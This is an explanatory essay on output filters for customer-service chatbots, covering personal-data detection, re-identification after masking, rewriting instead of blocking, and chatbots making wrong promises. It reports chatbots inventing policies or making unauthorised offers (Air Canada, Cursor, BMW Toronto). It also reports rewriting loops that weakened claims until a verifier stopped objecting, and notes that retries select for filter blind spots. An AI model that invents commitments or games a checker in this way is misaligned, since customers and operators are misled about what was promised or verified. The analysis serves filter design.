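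The shop's chatbot could therefore keep customers' addresses off the screen while still storing them in its logs and emailing them to the wrong firm through one of its tools. The first two gaps become more serious as models do more through tools and less through chat. On that page, AWS publishes no error rates for the filter.

### Results from tests

F1 combines precision, the share of detections that are correct, with recall, the share of the real personal data that the detector finds. A detector that masks every word has perfect recall but very low precision.

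Recall can be high for a number with a fixed format, even on messy documents. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, used scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, on which people had marked the personal data by hand. On 1,773 of these documents, Presidio detected 97% of those with a US Social Security number. Google's tool detected 93%, Amazon Comprehend 77% and Microsoft's commercial Azure service 70%. (Comprehend is a separate AWS product, so its figure doesn't apply to Bedrock.) But the researchers cared about eleven types of data, seven of which none of the tools covered. They gave up on automatic detection and used the hand-made marks instead.

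Precision falls when one type of personal data looks like other data, as a birth date looks like any other date. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports that in a test with 1,124 queries, only 50.78% of Presidio's birth-date detections were correct, because Presidio flags every date. The paper promotes a competing tool, but its explanation is plausible. The kitchen shop could have the same problem, since it prints far more delivery dates than birth dates.

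Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran an independent test of a free detection model that OpenAI released in 2026. On a set of English customer-support messages, the model found 84% of the personal data, but only 46% of its detections were correct. Its F1 varied greatly by type:

| Type of data | F1 |
|---|---|
| Email address | 0.975 |
| Phone number | 0.920 |
| Account number | 0.856 |
| Date | 0.533 |
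| Person's name | 0.394 |
| Address | 0.304 |

Uppala counted a detection only if it began and ended at exactly the right character. This is harsh on addresses, because a mask that hides the street but leaves the postcode gets no credit for the part it hides. Results also varied with the kind of text. On medical text, precision fell to 32% with recall of 82%, while on English financial documents precision was 64% and recall only 49%.

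Uppala also compared the model with Presidio on customer-support messages in four languages, giving Presidio a suitable spaCy model for each:

| Language | Presidio, F1 | OpenAI Privacy Filter, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.430 | 0.596 |
| French | 0.414 | 0.620 |
| German | 0.367 | 0.601 |
| Spanish | 0.366 | 0.645 |

OpenAI's model performed well across these languages, but all four use the Latin alphabet. On a more general test of detecting people's names, its F1 score was 0.40 in English, 0.03 in Ukrainian and 0.04 in Persian.

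*REDACT*, by Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) at the software company ServiceNow, tests detectors on the widest range of personal data types. The researchers generated texts in 25 languages with 51 types of personal data and ran five detectors on 1,000 of the texts. Presidio found only 7% of the most sensitive items, such as religion, health and criminal offences, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general language model, found 77%. Presidio also found 23% of items written out in full but only 2% of partial ones, such as "J. Smith" or the last digits of a number. Claude found 84% of the partial items. The researchers caution that generated text may state things like religion more clearly than real people do, which would inflate the language models' scores.

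Presidio's 97% and 23% results are compatible because the first covers one type of data it was built to find, while the second averages over dozens of types, many of which it has no detector for. Other differences come from the scoring. *PIIBench* (Jha, 2026) merged ten public datasets and measured 15% precision and 13% recall for Presidio, but about a quarter of the items in that test were entries from company accounts, such as revenue, which aren't personal data. Jha also measured an F1 of 0.13 for Presidio on email addresses, while *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) reports perfect precision and recall on them in two datasets. The most likely reason is that Jha split texts into tokens and required an exact match of boundaries and type. An operator would learn more by testing a detector on a few hundred of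 the shop's own messages than from any of these averages.

### Format, identity and disclosure

Even a detector with perfect scores might not protect anyone's privacy, because "personal data" can mean text that has a recognisable format, such as a card number, text that identifies someone, or text that reaches a person who shouldn't have it. Filters mostly test for the format and treat a match as a sign of the other two. *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection* (2025) notes that Presidio and Google's tool automatically treat any match with a known pattern as sensitive.

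Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot where her kettle will be delivered, and it replies with her own address. The address has a recognisable format and identifies her, but the reply tells nobody anything they shouldn't know. If the filter masks the address, she sees "We will deliver to {ADDRESS}" and can't spot a wrong house number.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what customers think of a mixer, and the chatbot summarises the complaints: "One buyer, who used to keep the lighthouse and now runs the island's only bakery, says it is too noisy." The summary contains no name, number or address for a filter to mask, but anybody on the island could identify her.

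| Text in an answer | Recognisable format | Identifies someone | Wrong recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test card number, in a guide for programmers | Yes | No | No |
| A customer's address, shown to her | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same address, shown to a stranger | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The baker's private complaint, shown to a neighbour | No | Yes | Yes |

A filter that masks card numbers and addresses stops the first three answers and allows the fourth. Only its decision about the stranger is correct. Larson and Leach found that the tools don't distinguish home addresses from business ones, so the filter would also wrongly mask the shop's own returns address.

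### Identifying people from masked text

As Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) explain in *RAT-Bench*, European law treats data as anonymous only if nobody is reasonably likely to identify the person, directly or indirectly. Data with only the names removed is therefore still covered by the law. Direct identifiers, such as a phone number, point to one person by themselves, while indirect identifiers do so in combination. Latanya Sweeney estimated that the combination of ZIP code, date of birth and gender is unique for 87% of Americans.

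Krčo and colleagues measured how often such combinations survive masking. They used US population statistics to generate medical conversations, chatbot sessions and meeting transcripts about invented people. Most of the texts contained one direct identifier and five indirect ones. They masked the texts with each of a dozen tools, then used a language model to try to recover the facts. They counted a person as re-identified if the model recovered a direct identifier, or if fewer than five Americans were likely to share the facts it had recovered.

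Presidio left 41% of people re-identifiable when identifiers were in their standard form and 77% when they had unusual spellings or formats. The averages across all the tools were 44% and 69%. Azure did best, at 22% and 33%, but partly by deleting a lot of harmless text. When the texts only hinted at the facts, masking barely helped, lowering the re-identification rate from 32% to an average of 28%. These figures compare tools and don't estimate the risk to an average person, because the researchers deliberately chose profiles that were easy to single out.

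Presidio worked much better in English than in Spanish or Chinese. In a smaller comparison, it left 48% of people re-identifiable in English, 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese. GPT-4.1, instructed to remove personal information, left between 24% and 26% re-identifiable in all three languages.

Chew, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI*, repeated the test with Malaysian names, addresses and identity numbers. In Bahasa Malaysia, the national language, Presidio left 40% of people re-identifiable and damaged the text so badly that its similarity to the original was only 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. OpenAI's Privacy Filter preserved the text but left 63% re-identifiable. Claude Haiku 4.5 left 23% or 29%, depending on its instructions, and kept most of the text intact. However, language models cost more to run than the other tools, and even a 23% rate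 falls far short of anonymity.

These three-way tests used invented people, whereas Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, used real people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit. They generated 822 interviews from public facts about these people and removed names and other direct identifiers. They then used Presidio to further mask a sample of 143 interviews whose subjects at least one AI model had correctly identified. At least one of twelve model set-ups still identified the person in 85.3% of the sample, and the average success rate of a single set-up fell only from 75.1% to 62.0%.

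The sample consists of people with a public presence whom a model had already identified once, so most customers of a kitchen shop should be much harder to find. But Presidio failed for a reason that also applies to them. It changed just 0.42% of the characters because the identifying details were mostly ordinary wording, such as a job together with a project and a period of years, which a better name detector would not have removed either.

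### Who may receive what

The address in the kettle answer poses a different problem, because the same string is harmless on one screen and a breach on another. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum explains why in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), where she argues that privacy means information flows according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it, not that it stays secret. A doctor usually respects those norms when passing a patient's information to a specialist, but breaks them by passing it to the patient's employer.

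Under this theory, whether a flow is appropriate depends on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it passes. The customer gave the shop her address for deliveries, and the chatbot keeps to those terms if it reads the address back to her. If a former partner types in her order number and gets the same answer, the flow is a breach, even though only the recipient has changed. A change in the terms can also cause a breach when the recipient stays the same. The courier may have the address to deliver a kettle, but not to send her advertisements.

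Bedrock lets the shop choose an action for each type of data and treat questions differently from answers. But its settings don't account for who is reading or why the data is being disclosed, so the shop has to mask addresses for everyone or for no one.

The theory doesn't supply a ready-made rule for a filter either, because people disagree about norms and a new kind of service may not have settled ones. A customer who complained about a mixer probably expected the staff to read her message, but she may never have considered whether a chatbot should summarise it for other shoppers. Nissenbaum compares the new practice with the established one and asks which better serves the values and purposes of the setting. That comparison takes human judgement and may have to cover several messages together, since disclosures that are each appropriate can expose someone when a reader combines them.

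The shop can handle the delivery address more simply, by comparing the address in the answer with the one on the signed-in account and leaving it unmasked if they match. This works as long as the user is the account holder. It would not help the baker, because no account record lists the facts by which her neighbours would recognise her.

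## Rewriting a response instead of blocking it

When a filter blocks an answer, the customer gets nothing, even if only one word was wrong. Many filters therefore try to repair a failed response and send the repaired version. The methods differ in how much of the text they change, how long they take and whether anything checks the result.

### From a masked word to a new answer

Masking changes the response less than other kinds of rewriting. When text matches a word list or a personal-data detector flags it, the system replaces that text with a label, which takes almost no extra time. The system usually doesn't check the response again, because the forbidden characters are gone, but the remaining text can still reveal what the label hides, as in the masked paragraph about banks.

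Deleting a flagged sentence is just as fast, and the rest of the response would normally pass the same filter on a second run. But the remaining sentences may mean something different without it, and a filter for abuse or competitors' names doesn't detect that change.

The program must identify which words caused the failure before it can replace them. A word list identifies them, but a classifier may give only a score for the whole text. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) describes a safety model that hides words one at a time and measures how much the unsafe score changes. Replacing the words with the largest effect should then make the text safe with few edits. A 100-word answer needs about 100 extra scorings, though a computer can run many of them at once. Scoring the edited text also serves as the second check. The researchers tested this on users' prompts, not on models' answers.

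A filter can also send the answer back to the model that wrote it, with a description of the problem. This requires a second generation and, if the programmer has included one, a second check. GOV.UK Chat takes an average of 10.7 seconds to answer, so one repair could roughly double the wait. The model may also repeat its mistake. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) warns that a model that corrects itself can reproduce the bias behind the original error.

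*SafeBehavior* (2025) limits such revisions to answers with a mid-range safety score, where the filter is unsure. The revision is supposed to keep the useful information and remove the harmful parts, much as people use euphemisms for uncomfortable subjects. The comparison is a little worrying because a euphemism can express the same harmful content in words the filter doesn't recognise.

The largest change is to have a second model rewrite the whole answer. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) tested this by giving GPT-4o each question, picture and answer. GPT-4o was told to judge whether each answer was safe, keep the safe ones unchanged and turn the unsafe ones into refusals or safer alternatives. This added one model call to every answer, with no check afterwards. Rewriting made the answers safer, but the paper's own method, which steers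 the model while it writes, was safer still and refused less often. The researchers measured safety and refusals, but not whether the rewritten answers kept their meaning.

### A rude answer about a refund

Suppose the kitchen shop takes back unwanted goods only if they are unused and were bought less than 30 days ago. A customer writes that she has had her £40 kettle for 45 days and no longer likes it. The model answers, "You've had six weeks to make up your mind, so stop moaning. Send it back and we'll give you your £40."

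A filter for abuse flags the rude answer and asks for a polite version. The model writes, "I'm sorry the kettle wasn't right for you. Please send it back and we'll refund your £40." This passes the filter, but the shop still doesn't owe the customer the money. The promise is also easier to believe because it looks like ordinary customer service. The rude version might have made her suspect a fault and ring the shop. Blocking the first answer would have stopped the false promise too, but only by luck, since the filter was checking for abuse.

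Deletion can make a true answer false. Suppose another customer asks whether he can return a mixer, and the model writes, "Yes, we'll refund you in full. That's only if you return it unused within 30 days, so don't be an idiot and bake with it first." This is rude but correct. If the filter deletes the sentence with the insult, the customer sees only "Yes, we'll refund you in full." A second check for abuse would pass this, and he may use the mixer and then ask for a refund. Replacing the insulting phrase with "so please don't bake with it first" would have kept the condition.

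### The filter in PLLuM

PLLuM is a family of Polish language models built by six research institutions with money from Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs. Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues (2025), in *PLLuM*, describe its filter, called Guard, which combines several of these methods. Guard is a proxy, a program that sits between the user and the model and passes messages in both directions. It runs on Guardrails AI's open-source software and handles a complete answer as follows:

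1. A detector based on Presidio replaces personal data, such as names and phone numbers, with labels such as [PERSON].
2. A dictionary and a set of text patterns look for slurs and other banned expressions. Three classifiers, trained on Polish text, look for harmful, erotic and aggressive content.
3. If the answer fails, Guard sends the model a "repair prompt" asking it to revise or remove the offending passage. The operator can choose a fixed message instead.
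4. Guard checks the repaired answer before sending it to the user.

In streaming mode, Guard collects text until a sentence is complete, checks the sentence and then releases it. At the first violation, it stops the stream and shows a refusal. It doesn't try to repair the response, because the user may already have read the earlier sentences and the user's app would have to remove them. With the answer about the mixer, the customer would read the promise of a full refund, followed by a refusal where the condition should have been.

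An independent ethics board wrote 1,600 test items for Guard, 1,000 of them forbidden and 600 allowed. Guard was right on 94% of both ordinary and adversarial prompts. Kocoń and colleagues report that Guard cuts unsafe answers and policy violations about tenfold and keeps 94% helpfulness on harmless questions. None of these figures measures whether a repaired answer kept its meaning, and the researchers don't report how long a repair takes.

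The aggression classifier is the weakest part, with 64% precision and 68% recall. The reported F1 of 0.76 must be a mistake, because F1 always lies between precision and recall. The test set had 544 aggressive texts and 1,702 neutral ones, so the classifier must have flagged about 12% of the neutral texts. If a chatbot is rarely aggressive, most of the answers it repaired because of this classifier would not have needed repair.

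### Experiments on toxic text

Researchers call this kind of rewriting detoxification. The new text should be inoffensive but mean the same as the original. Most of the experiments use social media posts, which are shorter and much ruder than a chatbot's answers.

Lai-Lopez, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025*, built a system that marks words from a toxic word list and has a model rewrite the text. A classifier then checks the result and sends it back for another rewrite if it gives a probability of toxicity above 0.5. They measured both toxicity and meaning, the latter as cosine similarity between embeddings of the old and new texts. These are their results for English:

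| System | Rewrites judged non-toxic | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|
| Competition baseline | 80.2% | 0.844 |
| Marked words, one rewrite | 89.9% | 0.676 |
| Marked words, more training, classifier check | 92.2% | 0.604 |

The rewrites became less toxic but also less faithful. The classifier check may not have caused the last drop in similarity, since the final system also had more training and a different test set. But the check sometimes led to a second rewrite that said only "Please be kind", whatever the original was about. The researchers count changing "You're an idiot" to "You're wrong" as a success. It probably is one on social media, but in a chatbot's answer the change would turn an insult into a factual claim.

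*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes the same conflict in newer methods, which can damage meaning or fluency if they are aggressive and can leave subtle toxicity behind if they are cautious.

The measurements are also unreliable. In *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025) compared automatic scores with native speakers' ratings of 20 detoxification systems in nine languages. In five of the languages, including English, the usual fluency score barely correlated with the ratings. They also criticise the usual similarity score for ignoring how a person would have rewritten the text. The shop has a further problem, because the similarity of two embeddings would probably barely change if a rewrite turned "30 days" into "60 days".

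Some texts have no acceptable rewrite. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025) describes how native speakers wrote reference rewrites for a competition. The organisers told them to delete toxic words only as a last resort and to skip texts that they couldn't make polite without losing the content. The Japanese annotator went through 3,488 sentences to produce 600 rewrites, mostly because the other sentences were toxic throughout. A filter that rewrites responses therefore also needs the option of blocking them.

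### Experiments on factual errors

A model that corrects factual errors needs evidence as well as feedback on what is wrong. *FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits an answer into single claims and searches the web for evidence on each. A model then uses the doubtful claims and the evidence to rewrite the answer. The system keeps the new version only if the evidence supports a larger share of its claims than it did in the original.

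On 200 answers, that share rose from 62–78% to 84–97%, depending on the language model used. However, the same tool guided the rewriting and measured the improvement. People who examined 30 of the corrected answers found that the system had fixed 67.4% of the false claims but preserved only 60.9% of the true ones. The researchers also ran the system on 100 true statements. A separate model classified 60–87% of them as having the same meaning afterwards, again depending on the language model used.

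The full method is also too slow for most live chats. It calls a language model to compare each claim with each passage of evidence, so ten claims and fifty passages could take about 500 calls. With all four language models, a version trained to make the correction in one call improved accuracy less than the full method did.

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) tracked individual claims through the whole process of answering, checking and rewriting. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about European guidelines on heart disease. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, compared each claim with passages from the guidelines. If it found a contradiction, GPT-5.4 rewrote the answer and the smaller model checked it again, for up to three rounds. The researchers tried four ways of finding passages and ran each three times,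 which gave 1,920 final answers at less than two cents each.

The checker flagged 606 claims in the first round. When the researchers examined these by hand, only 284 (47%) contradicted the guidelines. The checker was wrong about 235, and most of the rest followed another source or a different edition.

In 85% to 95% of cases, the process ended with the checker flagging nothing, but the answers weren't always better. After grouping repeated claims, the researchers found 75 different claims that the checker had wrongly rejected at least once. Rewriting made 15 of these false and 17 vaguer. They write that some claims were "weakened until the verifier stopped objecting". The checker still flagged 49 real errors in the final answers, 17 of which the corrections had introduced.

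### Trying again until the filter passes

Masimov and colleagues report that 1.7% of the final answers contained a real error, but this counts only errors that the checker still flagged. A doctor also reviewed 100 claims that the checker had accepted, without seeing its verdicts. The researchers estimate from this review that 3.2% of accepted claims, or about 452, were wrong, compared with the 284 that the checker caught. The estimate is rough, with a range of 95 to 963, but the checker may well have missed more errors than it found.

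Software that regenerates an answer until it passes a filter selects for answers in which the filter detects no problems. Those answers are good only if the filter measures what matters.

Suppose that for some question a share *b* of the model's drafts are bad. The filter misses a share *m* of the bad drafts and passes a share *g* of the good ones. If the software keeps trying until a draft passes, the probability that the customer gets a bad answer is

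*bm* / (*bm* + (1 − *b*)*g*)

If a filter checks only for rudeness, the effect of trying again on false promises like the one about the kettle depends on how polite they are. If they are as polite as correct answers, *m* equals *g* and the formula reduces to *b*, so trying again leaves them just as common. If they are more polite, as seems likely when the correct answer is a refusal, *m* is larger than *g* and trying again makes them more common.

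A filter that does look for false promises can also fail in this way. Suppose it misses 10% of bad drafts and passes 95% of good ones. On a question that the model gets wrong 10% of the time, only 1.2% of delivered answers are bad. But on a question that it gets wrong 99% of the time, the result depends heavily on the number of attempts:

| Drafts allowed | Customer gets a bad answer | Customer gets no answer |
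|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 89% |
| 3 | 27% | 71% |
| 10 | 62% | 32% |
| No limit | 91% | 0% |

These figures assume that each draft is independent of the last. Attaching the complaint breaks that assumption. It could help if the complaint is correct and the model can act on it, but it also reveals what the filter checks for. Either way, repeated failures suggest that the model can't answer the question, so the shop would do better to pass the customer to a person after one or two failed tries.

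### Keeping answers away from the threshold

Some developers train a model so that the filter blocks it less often. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, argue that this tends to produce answers that score close to the filter's threshold. If scores of 0.5 or higher fail and the model is rewarded only for passing, an answer that scores 0.49 earns the same reward as one that scores 0.02. The filter makes most of its mistakes near the threshold, where it both passes harmful answers and blocks harmless ones.

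They prove that, under mild assumptions, the system's value is lowest when an answer scores exactly at the filter's threshold. Let *t* be the filter's score, from 0 for safe to 1 for unsafe. As *t* rises, the value of showing the answer never increases and the value of blocking it never decreases. A well-chosen threshold is the score at which the two values are equal. Showing an answer that scores lower, or blocking one that scores higher, is therefore worth at least as much as doing either at the threshold.

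Their alternative, boundary guidance, therefore rewards distance from the threshold:

reward = *u* + |*t* − 0.5|

Here *u* is a quality score from another model. An answer that scores 0.45 for safety gets only 0.05 from the second term, while one that scores 0.02 or 0.98 gets 0.48. The term rewards clearly unsafe answers as much as clearly safe ones, but the filter will easily stop the unsafe ones.

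Ball and Haupt trained four small open models on 7,880 prompts: 4,000 jailbreak attempts, 3,000 ordinary requests and 880 harmful questions. GPT-4.1 then rated what a user would see after filtering, from 0 to 3 for harmfulness and from 1 to 4 for helpfulness.

| Model | Harmfulness before | Harmfulness after | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27 | 0.17 | +0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 | 0.04 | +0.03 |
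| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07 | 0.04 | +0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.14 | 0.03 | −0.05 |

All four models became less harmful with little loss of helpfulness. But it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from avoiding the threshold. Training on the quality score alone did about as well for the three Qwen models, and only Gemma was clearly safer with the extra term. The researchers also didn't train a model simply to pass the filter, so they didn't directly test whether doing so pushes answers towards the threshold.

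They also tried the distance term without the quality score. The smallest model then refused almost everything, while the larger ones scored well with GPT-4.1 as the judge. A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated all but the largest model less helpful than before.

An operator who can't retrain the model could apply the idea to rewriting by requiring a repaired answer to score below, say, 0.2 instead of 0.5. This would take more attempts and block more answers. It also wouldn't help the customer with the kettle, because a filter for abuse would give the polite false promise a score near 0. Boundary guidance would give that answer nearly the maximum reward, and Ball and Haupt acknowledge that their method may produce more of the harms that a classifier scores with high confidence but incorrectly.

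## Wrong promises and invented policies

Companies have already lost money and customers because of mistakes like the polite promise to refund a 45-day-old kettle. The replies looked ordinary to anyone who didn't know the company's rules.

### What a commitment is

The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) that people use some sentences to do things rather than describe them. Saying "I promise to pay you back", for example, makes a promise. Acts like this can't be false in the ordinary sense, but they can fail in other ways. If a passer-by smashes a bottle against a new ship and announces its name, the attempt is what Austin called a misfire. The ship still has no name, because the passer-by had no authority to give it one.

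John Searle worked out the conditions for promising in *Speech Acts* (1969). The speaker says they will do something. The listener wants it done, and it isn't obvious that the speaker would have done it anyway. A sincere speaker also intends to do it, although an insincere promise still binds. In Searle's view, the words are a promise because they count as taking on an obligation. They don't have to include the word "promise", so "We'll refund your £40" is enough.

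A chatbot doesn't fit this account well. Its statements are about what the shop will do, not about its own future acts, and it may not intend anything at all. But a customer naturally takes its words as the shop's. For a filter, it is therefore useful to define a commitment broadly, as a statement that binds, or appears to bind, the organisation to do or accept something. The definition includes apparent commitments because the filter has to act within seconds, before a court could rule on whether the statement binds anyone.

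A chatbot at the kitchen shop could get a commitment wrong in three ways:

- It misstates a policy. It tells a customer "You have 60 days to return it" when the shop allows 30.
- It makes an offer that nobody authorised, such as "We'll buy back your old mixer for £80." The shop may have no policy on old mixers, so the chatbot hasn't misreported one.
- It applies a true statement to the wrong customer. Suppose the shop gives caterers with trade accounts 60 days. "You have 60 days" is then correct for a caterer and wrong for someone who cooks at home.

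Checking whether a response states a policy correctly requires a copy of the policy. Checking an offer requires a record of what the staff approved, and checking whether a rule applies to a customer requires that customer's account details.

### The buy-back offer at BMW Toronto

In June 2026 the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported on Zack Giacomelli, who had bought a used 2021 BMW X3 from the dealership BMW Toronto in 2023. The car was back at the dealership with expensive problems, and he asked whether the dealer would buy it from him. He received a text message from "Quinn from BMW Toronto", who discussed the car with him and offered C$27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on his loan. The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot* quotes Quinn's description of the deal: "no money owing, and no cash back".

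Giacomelli was happy with this but asked for a little more, to see what would happen. Retellings of CBC's report give the figure as C$28,000 (The Autopian) or C$28,500 (Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*). Quinn replied that the amount sounded reasonable, said that "the team" would consider it and suggested an appointment: "Let's lock in today at 3:30."

Moments later, a sales consultant phoned to withdraw the offer. Giacomelli hadn't known that Quinn was a chatbot, and it had made a mistake. According to The Drive's *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3*, the dealer would now pay at most C$20,000, over C$7,000 less than Giacomelli owed. The dealership reinstated the original offer after CBC contacted it.

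The sales manager, Scott Shadbolt, told CBC that a miscommunication by an employee had led Quinn to treat the loan balance as the price. He also said that Quinn was only supposed to relay offers from human staff, not to negotiate. So the chatbot had copied a real figure correctly, to the cent, but the figure was the loan balance, not the price.

None of the filters described so far would have had a reason to stop the offer:

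| Filter | What it would find in Quinn's messages |
|---|---|
| Profanity list | No listed words |
| Abuse classifier | Friendly text, with a score near 0 |
| Competitor names | Only BMW Toronto, the dealer's own name |
| Personal data | Possibly the name "Quinn", but nothing wrong with the price |

A name detector might have replaced "Quinn" with {NAME} and left the offer of C$27,162.79 in the response. The loan balance is private financial information, but Giacomelli was entitled to know it.

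### Air Canada and Cursor

The best-known case of a misstated policy dates from November 2022, when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, the airline's discount for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could use a refund form to claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the date on the ticket. In fact, the airline didn't accept claims after the journey.

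*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Civil Resolution Tribunal, 2024), the decision in the small-claims case that followed in British Columbia, shows that the words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's reply linked to the page with the correct policy. Moffatt also phoned the airline that day and learned that each flight would cost about C$380 at the reduced rate, but there is no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule about claiming afterwards. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for the discount within a week of the first purchase and spent months exchanging emails with the airline. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

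Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of a website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (The figures in the decision contain two errors of addition, each worth C$10 to the airline. The damages should have been C$670.88.)

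Air Canada didn't explain how its chatbot worked. The conversation predated ChatGPT's release, so the false answer may have come from an outdated script rather than a language model. A filter would have received the same courteous paragraph in either case.

In April 2025, a language model invented a policy while answering customer support emails for Cursor, a program for writing code with AI. Some users had found that Cursor logged them out when they switched between computers. One of them wrote to support and got a reply from "Sam", an AI support bot, saying that a subscription covered only one device, for security reasons. No such rule existed, and the logouts came from a technical fault. Before Michael Truell, one of the company's founders, corrected the answer on Reddit, other users had read it and announced that they were cancelling. The company refunded the user who had complained and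 began labelling support emails written by AI.

PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) calls such inventions confabulations, meaning that a system that lacks the answer gives a plausible one instead. The bot's email was very plausible because many software companies do limit a subscription to one device, and at one of those companies the same email would have been correct.

### Identical answers under different policies

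The last point suggests that no filter, however good, can reliably recognise a wrong promise from its text. Suppose two kitchen shops rent the same chatbot and filter. A customer at each shop asks, "I've had my kettle for 45 days and don't like it. Can I send it back?" Both chatbots answer, "Yes, you have 60 days. Send it back and we'll refund your £40." The first shop allows 60 days, but the second allows only 30.

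1. The filter's verdict depends only on the text it is given.
2. The two shops can produce exactly the same text.
3. The answer is right at the first shop and wrong at the second.
4. By premises 1 and 2, the filter gives the same verdict at both shops.
5. Therefore, by premise 3, it makes a mistake at one of them.

If the filter passes the answer, the second shop has made a false promise, and if it blocks the answer, the first shop's customer doesn't learn that she can have her money back. Randomizing the decision doesn't help. A filter that blocks this text with probability *q* is wrong with probability *q* at the first shop and 1 − *q* at the second, so the two error probabilities always add up to 1.

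The argument applies whenever a fact that matters is missing from the text, even if the policy is simple and a program with full information could decide every case. The two shops could be the same shop before and after it changes its returns period, or even the same shop on the same day. "Yes, you can still return it" is right for a customer who bought her kettle 20 days ago and wrong for one who bought it 45 days ago. If neither mentions the date, a filter that has the full policy still can't tell the two cases apart.

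In practice, a filter won't see perfectly balanced pairs. Some wordings are usually right and others usually wrong. Let *p* be the probability that a promise is wrong, given everything the filter sees. If the filter passes the promise, it errs with probability *p*. If it blocks the promise, it errs with probability 1 − *p*. The best it can do is choose the smaller of the two, so its lowest possible error rate is

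average of min(*p*, 1 − *p*)

taken over all the texts it receives. Statisticians call this the Bayes error. A bigger model or more training data can bring a filter closer to it, but not below it. Only more information can lower the limit.

Here is an invented example, for a filter that a vendor sells to many shops with different policies. It receives 1,000 promises in three wordings:

| Wording | Answers | Wrong | Best verdict | Errors left |
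|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We'll refund you in full." | 600 | 60 | Pass | 60 |
| "You have 60 days to return it." | 300 | 120 | Pass | 120 |
| "Keep it and we'll refund you anyway." | 100 | 90 | Block | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 270 | | 190 |

The best possible filter gets 19% of these answers wrong and catches only 90 of the 270 wrong promises.

A filter can have a low error rate and still catch no wrong promises. Suppose 3% of promises are wrong and the wording gives no clue which. The filter then makes the fewest errors by passing every promise, and a vendor could truthfully advertise it as 97% accurate.

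The formula treats both kinds of error as equally bad, but a shop may not. If a missed wrong promise is *c* times as bad as a blocked good answer, the filter should block whenever *p* is above 1/(1 + *c*). With *c* = 4, the cut-off is 20%, and the filter should also block the promises of 60 days. It then catches 210 of the 270 wrong promises but blocks 190 good answers. The shops are better off even though total errors rise from 190 to 250.

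### Suspicious wording

One could object that exact twins are rare and that wrong promises can usually be recognized from their wording. For example, if "Keep it and we'll refund you anyway" (the third row of the table) is nearly always wrong, a filter can learn to block it.

The real cases aren't encouraging, because the chatbots' answers looked normal. Quinn's messages read like those of any salesperson who wants a customer to come in that afternoon. Air Canada's chatbot gave a specific deadline and named a real form, which people normally take as signs that an answer is reliable. Cursor's bot gave a plausible reason. This is to be expected, since developers train language models on enormous amounts of ordinary text, and a model that lacks the actual policy will produce something that resembles a typical one.

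The only real clue that the Air Canada answer was wrong was its link to a page that contradicted the answer. A filter that checks only the words would detect nothing odd about a link labelled "bereavement fares". Opening the link would have let the filter catch the mistake, but it would then have been using the airline's policy as well as the answer's text.

A filter that relies on wording also blocks correct answers about unusually generous policies. Some shops refund customers for a faulty item and let them keep it, because return postage costs more than the item is worth.

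A shop could test how well a promise's wording predicts whether it is wrong. Staff could mark a few hundred past promises as right or wrong, then train a classifier on some of them and test it on the rest. The test might overstate how useful the wording is, because the classifier can learn the shop's current policy instead of general signs of falsehood. If the shop allows returns for 30 days, the classifier will soon learn that "60 days" is wrong. If the shop later extends the period to 60 days, the classifier will start blocking correct answers.

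### Blocking every promise

The shop could instead block every commitment, right or wrong. This would catch all 270 wrong promises in the example, but it would also block 730 good answers.

Filtering out wrong promises is also hard because, as Searle noted, a promise doesn't need any particular words. Air Canada's chatbot told customers to complete a form within 90 days, which implied that the airline would pay without saying so. A filter broad enough to catch that would also block much ordinary advice about filling in forms.

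A filter that blocks promises wouldn't have helped Cursor either, because "one device per subscription" is a restriction. It did damage by telling customers that they had less than they had paid for. The same filter would let through "Sorry, we don't take back opened kettles", even if the shop does take them back, so most of the remaining errors would go against the customer. Stopping false refusals as well would mean blocking every statement about policy, and it's hard to see how the chatbot would then be useful.

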